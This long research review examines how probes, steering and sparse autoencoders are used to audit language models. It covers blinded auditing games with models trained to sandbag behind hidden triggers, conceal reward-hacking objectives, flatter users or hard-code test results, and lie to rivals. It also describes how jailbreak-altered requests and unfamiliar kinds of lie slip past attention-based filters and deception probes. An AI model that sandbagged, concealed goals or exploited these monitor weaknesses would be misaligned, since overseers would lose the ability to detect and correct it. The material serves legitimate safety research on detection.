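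If the agent chooses to copy the file whenever its reasoning is truncated at sentence 12 or later, and neutral filler does not have the same effect, the auditor may say that the text up to sentence 12 was enough to produce the choice when the agent had to act at once, and that nothing later in this text reversed it. This doesn't show that the agent would have made the same choice if it had written different sentences after the twelfth, or that it had no leaning towards copying the file before then. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer can itself push a model to commit when it might otherwise have kept deliberating.

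An intervention helps show when the model made its choice only if the auditor limits when the intervention acts. Steering throughout the text, as in the tool-call experiments, does not distinguish an early decision from one that forms during the reasoning. The auditor could instead run three separate tests, steering only before sentence 1, only during sentences 1 to 12, and only after sentence 12. If only the first intervention changed the outcome, and the same steering worked at later points in other cases, that would be evidence of an early choice. The auditor would still have to check whether the first intervention worked by changing the reasoning that followed.

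An auditor could test commitment more directly by leaving the hidden states alone and letting the agent continue many times from the same point, without forcing it to act. If the agent copied the file in 40 of 100 continuations from sentence 11 and in 98 of 100 from sentence 12, the auditor could reasonably say that sentence 12 had largely settled the choice in this run.

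## What probes find that models do not use, and what models use that probes miss

Probes can find information that a model does not use, as they did with the rhyme at the newline in Qwen3-32B. A hidden state can also affect the output even though probes recover little from it. An auditor who relies on a probe can therefore mistake unused information for the cause of a behaviour, or dismiss a hidden state that matters because the probe's accuracy was low.

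### Removing what a probe finds

Amnesic probing, which tests whether a model uses what a probe detects, was already in use when Belinkov (2021) reviewed the strengths and weaknesses of probing in *Probing Classifiers*. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Amnesic Probing* and applied it to BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on from BERT's representations, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

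In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started at 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
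| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT clearly needs information about parts of speech. Information about phrase boundaries is also easy to decode, but removing it did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. They also count grammatical relations as important, but the evidence is weaker, because removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions at random did almost as much damage as removing information about those relations. Probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removal, although six properties are too few to detect anything but a strong correlation.

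The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, BERT's initial accuracy was 57.7%. Removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT seems to make slight use of phrase boundaries when it has to guess a word, so a finding that a model does not use some information may hold only for the task tested.

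### A right answer that the model does not give

A language model can answer wrongly even though its hidden state contains the right answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts that assigned one word to KEY1, such as "apple", and another to KEY2, such as "banana". The prompts had 256 tokens of filler after each assignment, with the wrong word scattered through the filler. The model then had to give the value of KEY1 from about 50 possible answers. They call an error on such a task a procedural hallucination, because the prompt determines the answer.

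The model was right in 20% of cases. In 64% of its errors, it named one of the possible words, but the wrong one. To find out whether the right word was still decodable in these cases, Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the token where the model answers, using half of the 800 prompts for training and the other half for testing. In the final layer, the probe identified the right word in 73.9% of the test cases where the model had named a wrong one, compared with about 2% by chance. Halfway through the model, the probe's accuracy was only 8.3%.

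The model's output matrix and the probe are both linear readouts of this final vector. The probe usually gave the right word in cases where the output matrix gave a wrong word the highest score.

Karim and colleagues describe the information as present but not used, which is a stronger claim than the probe supports. The hidden state may have raised the right word's score, but by too little to overtake the wrong one. Removing the probe's directions, as in amnesic probing, and checking whether the right word's score falls would show whether the model ignores the information or uses it too weakly to change its answer. To look for the source of the errors, Karim and colleagues used patching in the instruction-tuned version of the model, copying the outputs of single components from runs with random filler into runs with the distracting filler. Copying the attention output in layer 33 restored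 18% of the right word's lost lead over its competitor. The distracting filler therefore seems to interfere with how attention brings the right word to the answer position.

The correct word also became harder to decode as the task became harder. With 512 tokens of filler after each assignment, the model never answered correctly, and the probe's accuracy fell to 39.0%. When the prompt assigned several values to the same key and asked for the first, the probe's accuracy was 35.4% with 256 tokens of filler and 12.4% with 512. In many of these cases, the final hidden state may not have contained the answer in usable form. In a longer version of the KEY1 task, repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised the model's accuracy from 0 to 399 out of 400. This shows that the model could interpret the question, but not that the original assignment had remained available, because the repetitions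 supplied new copies.

Here, distracting text led a model to output a false value while its hidden state contained the true one, though the model had no apparent reason to deceive anyone. An auditor who saw this mismatch might suspect the model of lying.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, investigated which parts of a probe's signal affect a model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and instructed it to answer each one incorrectly with "True" or "False". Their probe, a direction w in the layer 20 hidden state at the prompt's last token, separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 98%.

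They used a sparse autoencoder to write the hidden state h as a sum of features. Each feature has a fixed direction dᵢ and an activation fᵢ, which measures how strongly it is present for a given statement. The probe's score is then approximately

w · h ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + …

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features in two ways. The probe ranking used the size of w · dᵢ, which is large when a feature's direction lines up with the probe's. The model ranking used how much a small change in fᵢ would alter the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False", averaged over the statements. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common (11%), though this is well above the two or three expected by chance.

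They then compared three groups of equal size. Shared features ranked high in both lists, probe-only features ranked high only for the probe, and random features came from the rest. To ablate a group, they subtracted its contribution from the hidden state and let the model continue:

h̃ = h − (the sum of fᵢdᵢ over the features in the group)

Removing 16 shared features flipped the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it for 27%. Removing probe-only features flipped it for 6%, and removing random features for 1%.

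To check that the ablations had not caused general damage, Tiwari and colleagues interpreted flips only if the model still produced "True" or "False", which it always did. This is a weak check for one-word answers, because a damaged model could still choose between the two words almost at random. The amount each ablation removed is better evidence. The 16 features most aligned with the probe made up 13.9% of the hidden state's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared features, yet ablating the shared features flipped about twice as many answers. If general damage had caused the flips, the larger ablation would probably have flipped more.

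The gap between 27% and 6% is the largest they found. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the model ignores what the probe detects. The problem is that ranking features by w · dᵢ leaves out how active they are. A feature with w · dᵢ = 2 and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.2 to the probe's score, while one with w · dᵢ = 0.5 and an activation of 4 adds 2. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features using both factors, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction. The paper's title is therefore broader than its main result, which is that a probe's weights alone are a poor guide to the features that matter.

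The flips did not make the model more honest either. In a sample of 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Part of the imbalance arose because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but "True" answers also flipped at a higher rate (12%, compared with 4% of "False" answers). The shared features seem to push the model towards answering "True" whether or not the statement is true, so an auditor who found them could not claim to have found features that control lying.

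A sparse autoencoder can also leave out most of what a probe detects. Tiwari and colleagues tried the same method on a Qwen3-8B probe that detects code written to cheat its tests, and the autoencoder's features preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Removing selected features changed about a third of the probe's predictions when the probe was applied to the autoencoder's reconstruction, but almost none when it was applied to the original hidden state. An auditor who doesn't first check how much of the signal the autoencoder preserves could wrongly conclude from such an ablation that the probe's signal has no effect on behaviour.

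### Influence that probes miss

Elazar and colleagues assumed that a model cannot use information if a probe for it does no better than chance. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give reason to doubt this, although their evidence comes from images. They trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes in an image. The model divides the image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, called CLS, collects information from the patches for the final prediction.

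One image contains objects A and B, and another contains only A. In the middle layers, copying the hidden state at A from the first run into the second changed the model's count from 1 to 2, and the reverse copy changed it from 2 to 1. Since A looks the same in both images, the hidden state at A must also contain something about the rest of the image, and the model uses it.

In the layers where copying had this effect, linear probes could not reliably predict the number of objects from an object's token. Their accuracy exceeded 90% only in the final layers, where copying the same tokens no longer changed the count. At the CLS token, the probes passed 90% by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the count only near the end. An auditor who chose tokens and layers by probe accuracy would have picked the wrong ones in both cases. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention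 gathers the count from the object tokens in the middle layers and has stopped by the final layers, where those tokens still contain the count but no longer affect the result.

Probe accuracy was low partly because the probes had to choose the exact count from ten possibilities, whereas the patch in the example only had to tip the model from one object to two. Rough information could be enough for the patch but not for the probe. This fits another of Huang and Chang's examples, in which copying one object's token from a three-object image into a one-object image raised the count to 2 but never to 3. The probes also had only 750 training images, and the patching covered 20 image pairs from a single model. The information was hard to decode, but Huang and Chang did not show that it was undetectable.

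To establish the same result for a language model, researchers would have to patch a hidden state that arises in ordinary text and change the output in a predicted way. They would then have to show that probes at the same layer and token cannot detect the specific difference that caused the change. The probes should include nonlinear ones and succeed in a positive control.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) gives partial evidence that models use information that probes miss. Nadaf tested six language models on 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. For each task, he made a steering vector from prompts with and without worked examples, and added it to new prompts to make the model perform the task. He also used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to earlier layers, to look for the answer in runs without steering. In 10 of the 72 combinations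 of task and model, steering worked but the logit lens did not find the answer at any layer. A small MLP probe with a control task found it in five of those ten.

The other five cases are weak evidence that models use information no probe can find. Three of them concern the colours of objects, and there are so few common colours that the probe scored at least as high on the control task as on the real one. It could hardly have passed the test even if the colour had been decodable. The criteria for success also differed, since steering usually succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, whereas the decoders had to identify its first token. Nadaf also looked for the answer in runs without steering, where the model may never have computed it.

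### Harmful intent and harmful outcomes

Even a reliable probe can mislead an auditor who expects it to predict something its labels don't describe. Some safety filters compute a score from a model's attention weights or hidden states before the model writes anything, and block requests that score too high. Developers usually validate these scores by checking that they separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* whether the scores also predict which harmful requests will succeed.

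Harmful intent is a property of the request, so its label is the same for every model. The outcome of the request also depends on how a particular model responds and who judges the response.

Luo and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly with a score based on attention weights. They gave the model 100 harmful requests, each in a plain version and a version altered to get past its safeguards, along with harmless requests in matching versions. The model produced harmful text for 5% of the plain harmful requests and 27% of the altered ones. The score was worse at separating harmful from harmless requests in the altered versions, with an AUROC of 80.3%, compared with 93.6% for the plain versions.

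When Luo and colleagues used the same score to separate the 27 altered requests that succeeded from the 73 that failed, the AUROC was 22.0%, far worse than guessing. Four other internal measures, three of them also based on attention, scored between 14.5% and 24.8%. A filter that blocked 5.7% of harmless requests stopped 31 of the 73 harmful requests that would have failed anyway, but only 4 of the 27 that succeeded. It still prevented more harm than random blocking at the same rate would have.

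One plausible reason for the reversal is that the model refuses requests it recognises as harmful, so those that succeed tend to be ones it does not recognise. Luo and colleagues cite earlier findings that successful attacks suppress a model's internal signs of harmfulness, but their own experiments do not establish the cause. The reversal did not appear when they repeated the test with Mistral's own score and responses. The AUROC was 47.0%, about the same as guessing. The Llama result rests on only 27 responses that an automated judge classified as successes. A second automated judge classified only 14 of them as successes, though the AUROC was again 22.0%.

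The same attention measurements did contain information about the outcome. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on them to predict whether a request had succeeded, and it reached an AUROC of 93.0%. Its AUROC was 87.5% on types of alteration absent from the training data, and only 72.5% on a separate collection of requests.

### Probes as detectors

These results do not rule out probes as detectors. A monitor needs only a correlation that holds reliably where it operates, even though explaining a model's behaviour requires identifying a cause. Probes also require little compute. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a linear probe adds about 4,000 multiplications per token to the billions the model already performs. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists earlier probes for hidden backdoors and deceptive outputs.

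*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that probes could detect errors by medical language models, but steering did not correct them. The probe's confidence was uncorrelated with how much steering helped (a correlation of −0.002). The signal could still be used to decide when the system should withhold an answer, because that requires only that the signal predict errors.

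But the correlation may fail in new conditions, and a probe can pass its validation without revealing this. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which the prompt contains a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. He trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival in every test. He then trained a linear probe to detect the secret value, using only conversations with the ally. On conversations with the rival, the probe's AUROC was 0.6%, meaning it ranked almost every pair of 0 and 1 cases in the wrong order.

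The probe may have learned to detect the answer the model should give rather than the true value, because the two are always the same in conversations with the ally. With the rival they are opposites, so such a probe would get the truth backwards even if the model had not learned to hide it. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 100% on the same hidden states, so the truth was still decodable. This probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the true value from the expected answer. Since the prompt states the value, the probe may have detected a copy of it, and Jayabahu does not claim that the model uses this information.

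In another of his experiments, two probes for Llama-3.1-8B classified every held-out conversation with the ally correctly, but their AUROCs on the same conversations with the rival were 8.0% and 98.6%. An auditor who tested the probes only on honest conversations could not have known which one to trust. Choosing between them requires examples in which the model is known to deceive, which researchers often obtain by training a model to do so.

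## Blinded audits of models with planted faults

A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a known fault. They can give it to auditors who don't know what the fault is, or whether there is one, and then compare the auditors' verdict with the fault they planted. Most experiments on probes test a single method whose users already know the right answer. A blinded audit also tests whether auditors can choose between conflicting results, and whether they believe a correct result.

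### Deception probes and new kinds of lie

Auditors call a method white-box if it uses a model's internal state and black-box if it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. One common white-box method is the deception probe, which scores a response as honest or deceptive from the hidden states behind it. Goldowsky-Dill and others developed an influential version in 2025. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, followed a similar recipe. They told a model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character making statements about the world, added a true or false statement, and trained a linear probe to distinguish the resulting hidden states. The score of a new response is the probe's average output over its t tokens:

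score = [(w · h₁ + b) + … + (w · hₜ + b)] / t

One way to set the threshold is to score ordinary conversations and take the value that only 1% or 2% of them exceed.

The share of deceptive responses that a probe catches can depend heavily on the threshold for flagging them. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 97.9% for a probe that detects false statements by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8% of the runs containing such statements at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. It used hidden states from GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed transcripts written by Gemini. It could therefore detect only what could be inferred from the transcripts, and nothing that Gemini represented internally but did not write.

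Deception probes also tend to lose accuracy on kinds of deception missing from their training data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-played deception and tested it on three other sets of examples from Goldowsky-Dill and others. Its AUROC was 87.4% and 70.6% on two sets about insider trading, and 60.6% on examples of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on an evaluation.

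The hidden states still contained enough information for a probe to do better. Yoo and Skapars reduced them to 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-play examples varied most. Probes trained on each of the three test sets, using only these components, had AUROCs between 86.9% and 95.0%. The original probe had evidently learned a direction that worked for little besides role-play.

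They then looked for a smaller group of components that would carry over. With about 14 of them, a probe trained only on role-play reached 83.2% on sandbagging. But they had chosen those components using labelled examples of sandbagging, which an auditor usually doesn't have. When a language model chose components from descriptions of what each one seemed to represent, the AUROC on sandbagging rose only from 60.6% to 66.2%, though on the harder insider-trading set it rose from 70.6% to 88.1%.

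*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or facts about the world, worked well on four others, including logic and ethics. They did little better than guessing on two kinds of lie, with AUROCs of about 55%. In the first, the model abandoned its own answer to agree with the user. In the second, the user had asked for statements from a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the user's expectation and counted as the lie. This case separates truth from the expected answer, much as Jayabahu's game with an ally and a rival did.

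A probe trained on all these domains together performed well on every one. Ying and colleagues could also predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer to a new domain (R² = 0.98). They compared its direction with that of a probe trained on the new domain, giving more weight to directions along which the test data varied more. This comparison helps explain past failures, but an auditor can't make it without labelled examples of the new kind of lie.

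A developer's later training can also reduce a probe's accuracy. Probes trained on other kinds of truth and tested on lies told to agree with the user had an average AUROC of 74% in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 62% in the chat version.

These failures may occur partly because a model has many directions correlated with deception. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, removed such directions one after another, as in amnesic probing, and counted between 20 and nearly 100, depending on the model. Some may be redundant copies, but a probe trained on a narrow set of examples could easily learn a mixture of directions that works only on that set. More varied training can help. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes for Gemma 3 models failed on unfamiliar writing styles but recovered to an average AUROC of about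 98% after training on varied ones. An auditor can vary the style of the examples fairly easily, but including a kind of deception that nobody has yet observed is harder.

### The sandbagging game

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), FAR.AI and Anthropic, used deception probes in an auditing game they published in December 2025. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to find out which were sandbagging. The red team trained two of the models to imitate a weaker model on some tests unless a hidden trigger was present. It also gave three of the five odd habits that were unrelated to sandbagging but might look suspicious.

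The tests covered reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe. The blue team had a small reference model for comparison, which it knew to be benign. The team was not allowed to compare the five models with each other, because a real auditor would often have only one.

In phase 1, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. In phase 2, it had another 80 and could also fine-tune the models. The table shows the team's estimated probability that each model was a sandbagger.

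| Model | Truth | Distracting habit | After phase 1 | After phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign | Double negatives, repeated answer options | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | None | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Benign | Switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges | Same as Baobab | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | None | 95% | 95% |

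The team classified one of the five models correctly in phase 1 (Oak) and two in phase 2 (Cedar and Maple). The percentages it gave probably overstate its confidence, because to win it had to give every sandbagger at least a 90% chance of sandbagging and every benign model at most 50%.

The phase 1 verdicts came mostly from transcripts and prompting. Cedar's wrong answers resembled the honest mistakes of a weaker model, and the team wrote that it was "the only model that should be deployed". The mistakes of benign models, by contrast, often looked deliberate. An automated analysis flagged Baobab's 49.9% on the science questions as a possible attempt to seem neither too weak nor too strong. Yew was a copy of the reference model with extra layers that did nothing, but the team had expected a more capable model and so found Yew's behaviour suspicious. Prompts designed to bring out hidden ability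 helped some benign models more than they helped Cedar.

The deception probes gave a better indication. Cedar's probe scores were high across many tests, relative to both scores on ordinary conversations and the reference model's scores, and no other model's were as consistently high. After the game, Taylor and colleagues checked the result against a version of Cedar with the trigger present. That version's scores were lower, even when they compared only questions both versions got right or only questions both got wrong. Tic-tac-toe was an exception, with higher scores when Cedar played well than when it blundered.

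The blue team saw the high scores during the game but did not rely on them because it could not establish what the probes had learned to detect. Other results also gave it reason for doubt. In Baobab, the double negatives and repeated answer options set off the probe. The team could see this but could not subtract the effect to find out whether any sign of sandbagging remained. Maple's scores also looked high, but only because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared when Taylor and colleagues later used a larger, more varied set.

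Oak's probe failed in a different way. As a positive control, the team had instructed the models to sandbag and checked whether their probe scores rose. Oak's scores did not rise, so the team discarded its probe. Later analysis confirmed that Oak's scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when the trigger was present.

The red team had expected probes to be less useful on tasks such as hacking, because a model can fail at them without saying anything false. That doesn't fully explain why Oak's probe also failed its control. Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers, wrote in a commentary on the game that they still didn't understand why the double negatives caused only false alarms in Baobab but seemed to make Oak's probe useless.

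The score of one in five is therefore a poor measure of the probes. If the team had followed them, it would probably have caught Cedar, but it would still have had no evidence against Oak and might have accused Baobab and Maple. Taylor and colleagues believe that the probes would have led to somewhat better predictions. This does not show that auditors can use probes to clear a model, because the only negative result that mattered came from a probe that did not work.

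In phase 2, the team fine-tuned models on a single correct demonstration from a test and measured how much their scores on that test improved. Cedar improved so much that the team raised its estimate that the model was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time to try the same training on Oak with the hacking challenges, where Taylor and colleagues later found that it raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The team tested Oak only on tasks where the model was not sandbagging, saw little to worry about, and changed a correct verdict to a wrong one.

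Fine-tuning also improved benign models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the reference model gained 10 on some of the reasoning questions. Such gains are acceptable to a developer who only wants to measure a model's ability accurately, but an auditor who treats every large improvement as evidence of sandbagging will wrongly flag benign models.

Other white-box methods, tried only after the game, did not clearly change the outcome. Probes trained on prompted sandbagging detected Cedar on only some tests and failed on Oak. Sparse autoencoders revealed suspicious features in both sandbagging models, including some related to hedging and programming errors. But in the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, the most active feature during the tests was one for explaining why the model could not fulfil an unethical request. An auditor who saw that feature in an unfamiliar model might well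 have taken it as a sign of sandbagging.

Real sandbagging might be easier to find. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the game, points out that a genuinely deceptive model would probably have to reason about when and how to underperform, and that this reasoning could expose it. Cedar and Oak had learned the behaviour directly, so they did not need to reason about it. Taylor and Bloom suspect that the two models did not represent themselves as sandbagging at all, which would give a deception probe less to detect. In an easier trial game, a model that had learned to sandbag from explicit instructions sometimes made mistakes that were obviously intentional.

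An audit could also be harder, because a model that understands it might actively resist it. The rules barred the red team from training its models to evade probes, but a malicious developer could do so. The results come from one blue team and ten models across both games, so they can reveal ways an audit might fail but can't establish how often it would.

### A hidden objective, and what access to internals added

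Auditors did better in an earlier game that Marks and others ran in 2025. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four blinded teams found the objective.

The teams in the two games had different tasks. Marks and others gave their teams no benign models, as Taylor and Bloom note, so there was no risk of wrongly flagging one. Those teams had to identify an unknown objective, for which a single strong clue may be enough. The sandbagging team already knew what it was looking for and had to weigh the evidence for and against it in five models. Distracting habits in the models do more harm to that kind of audit.

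The teams also had different levels of access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites the game because a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team that could only send prompts and read responses did not. This result supports giving auditors deeper access, but it does not show that white-box methods were responsible for the success, because the successful team had the training data as well as the weights.

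Auditors with access to the training data can find a fault without analyzing hidden states, for instance by searching the text for documents that describe it. The data can also make white-box methods more effective by suggesting which features to look for. To measure how much access to internals contributes, researchers would need to give some teams the weights without the training data and others the training data without the weights.

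### White-box and black-box tools in AuditBench

AuditBench comes closer to isolating how much model internals contribute to an audit, because its auditor has no access to training data. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours.

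The auditor was an automated agent built on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, with or without one additional tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied texts, which the audited model continued outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools, which forced the opening words of a reply or made the model write the user's side of the conversation, reached 51.6% and 53.2%. Without the second language model, these three techniques did no better than ordinary conversation, so much of the benefit came from trying many inputs automatically.

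No white-box tool did as well. The researchers tested the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, two forms of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's hidden states. The effect of these tools depended on how the researchers had trained the audited model. They planted each behaviour by training the model on either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. To stop the models from confessing, they used either supervised fine-tuning on examples of good concealment or KTO, a method that also penalises examples of confession.

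| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Average effect of the white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Supervised fine-tuning | Little change, at about 34% |
| Documents | KTO | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | KTO | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

A tool could reveal relevant evidence without improving the audit. One hidden behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated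 those instead.

In other cases, a white-box tool clearly helped. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. For one of these models, the agent found this scepticism in one of 16 audits with conversation alone, in eight with the sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle. It did slightly better with two of the black-box tools, finding it in 15 audits with each.

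These success rates measure how well one agent used each tool. A more capable agent or an experienced researcher might have recognised what the programming features meant. AuditBench also does not measure false accusations, because every model in it had a hidden behaviour and the agent faced no penalty for nine wrong guesses out of ten.

None of the tools was a trained deception probe. Probes may be better suited to the narrower task of judging a model's denial when an auditor already suspects a particular goal and asks about it. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) tested this with two model organisms that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had it. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not have told which model was lying. The probe's AUROC was 99.5%. At a threshold set on data like its training examples,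 it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

The probe was trained on 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false, nearly always because the context or common knowledge contradicted it. In a typical case, a model answered a question wrongly and then claimed to have answered it accurately. The hidden-goal test was therefore a hard test of whether the probe could generalize beyond its training data, and earlier work by Cooney and others had found probes ineffective in the same setting. Hollinsworth and colleagues used broader training data and a more powerful probe, a small transformer that combined information from several layers and tokens, so either could account for the improvement.

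A general difference between the two models' hidden states might also produce a high AUROC, even if the probe did not detect lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues report evidence against this explanation: an AUROC of up to 99.7% for distinguishing a model's true hidden goal from other goals. The auditor would still need to name the right goal, but a black-box search could supply candidates for a probe like this to check.

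### How the planting affects the audit

Across all tools in AuditBench, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. An auditor who had validated a tool only on the easiest type would greatly overestimate how well it works on other types.

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) investigated whether side effects of the training account for some of these differences. They argue that researchers should check that a model shows the planted fault, keeps its general abilities, and has no unusual traces of the training in its reasoning or hidden states. Otherwise, researchers may learn little from auditing it about the models that companies release.

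Wang and colleagues first re-examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. These models followed the rule, but they had only 85.7% of the original model's score for conversation quality and 46.7% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with DPO, a method that teaches a model to prefer one response to another, and this recovered much of what the models had lost. The logit lens tended to become more useful for finding the rule in the models whose general abilities improved most.

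A second set of 19 models showed a similar relationship, with the logit lens revealing more about the planted fault in models that did better on a test of general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Damage from training could therefore make a white-box tool look worse than it would on an ordinary model. Training can also make a tool look better. Minder and others found that training a model on a narrow set of examples leaves traces in its hidden states that an observer can use to identify the subject of the training.

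Wang and colleagues then trained their own models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, to show one of three biases when answering medical questions. Some diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, some recommended more aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose lower doses for Asian patients. An automated auditor investigated 163 of these models, first with conversation alone and then with white-box tools as well.

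It was best at finding the racial bias and worst at finding the age bias. All three white-box tools helped it find the racial bias, while steering towards honesty made audits for age bias less successful. Greater medical accuracy correlated with more relevant evidence in the hidden states among the models with the racial bias (0.49), while better conversation quality correlated with less of it among those with the gender bias (−0.40). So greater realism doesn't consistently make a model organism easier or harder to audit.

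The auditor did better in the black-box audits when models gave the patient's race, sex or age as a reason in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79), which is a simpler explanation for much of the variation in those audits. A training method that happens to make models mention their bias more often would therefore make auditors look more skilful.

These relationships are all correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that realism itself causes a tool to succeed or fail. The results still give auditors a reason to test their tools on faults planted in several different ways. However, researchers plant most of these faults through brief extra training on a narrow subject. A harmful tendency that develops gradually during a model's main training may leave different traces, or none that current tools can detect.

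### How much access an audit needs

In 2024, Casper and others argued that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. AISI's auditing game partly supports this, since the most promising methods in it, fine-tuning and probes, both require deeper access than outside evaluators often get. But in AuditBench, the best black-box tools did better than any white-box tool.

Goyal and colleagues treat access as one of several resources an auditor might trade off against each other. They simulated audits that varied in level of access, number of queries and computing power, measured by the size of the auditor's probe. In one set of simulations, the probe had to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had answered whether simple statements were true, and some had been told to lie. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the question and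 the reply. Higher levels added a summary of the word probabilities, then the hidden states of one layer after another, starting from the output.

The first hidden layer raised the AUROC by an average of 13 percentage points, and each further layer added 1 point or less. With 100 example transcripts and one hidden layer, the AUROC was 92%, slightly better than the 90% reached with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it was 98%. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 3.5 points. For this task, more transcripts could make up for most of the difference when an auditor cannot get hidden states. An auditor who can get one layer has little reason to insist on the rest.

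The comparison probably exaggerates the value of hidden states. The probe received the text only as a compressed count of its words, without their order, and a capable language model reading the same replies might have detected more lies. The hidden states may also have contained traces of the instruction to lie, which Goyal and colleagues had deliberately withheld from the probe. A real audit may involve no such instruction.

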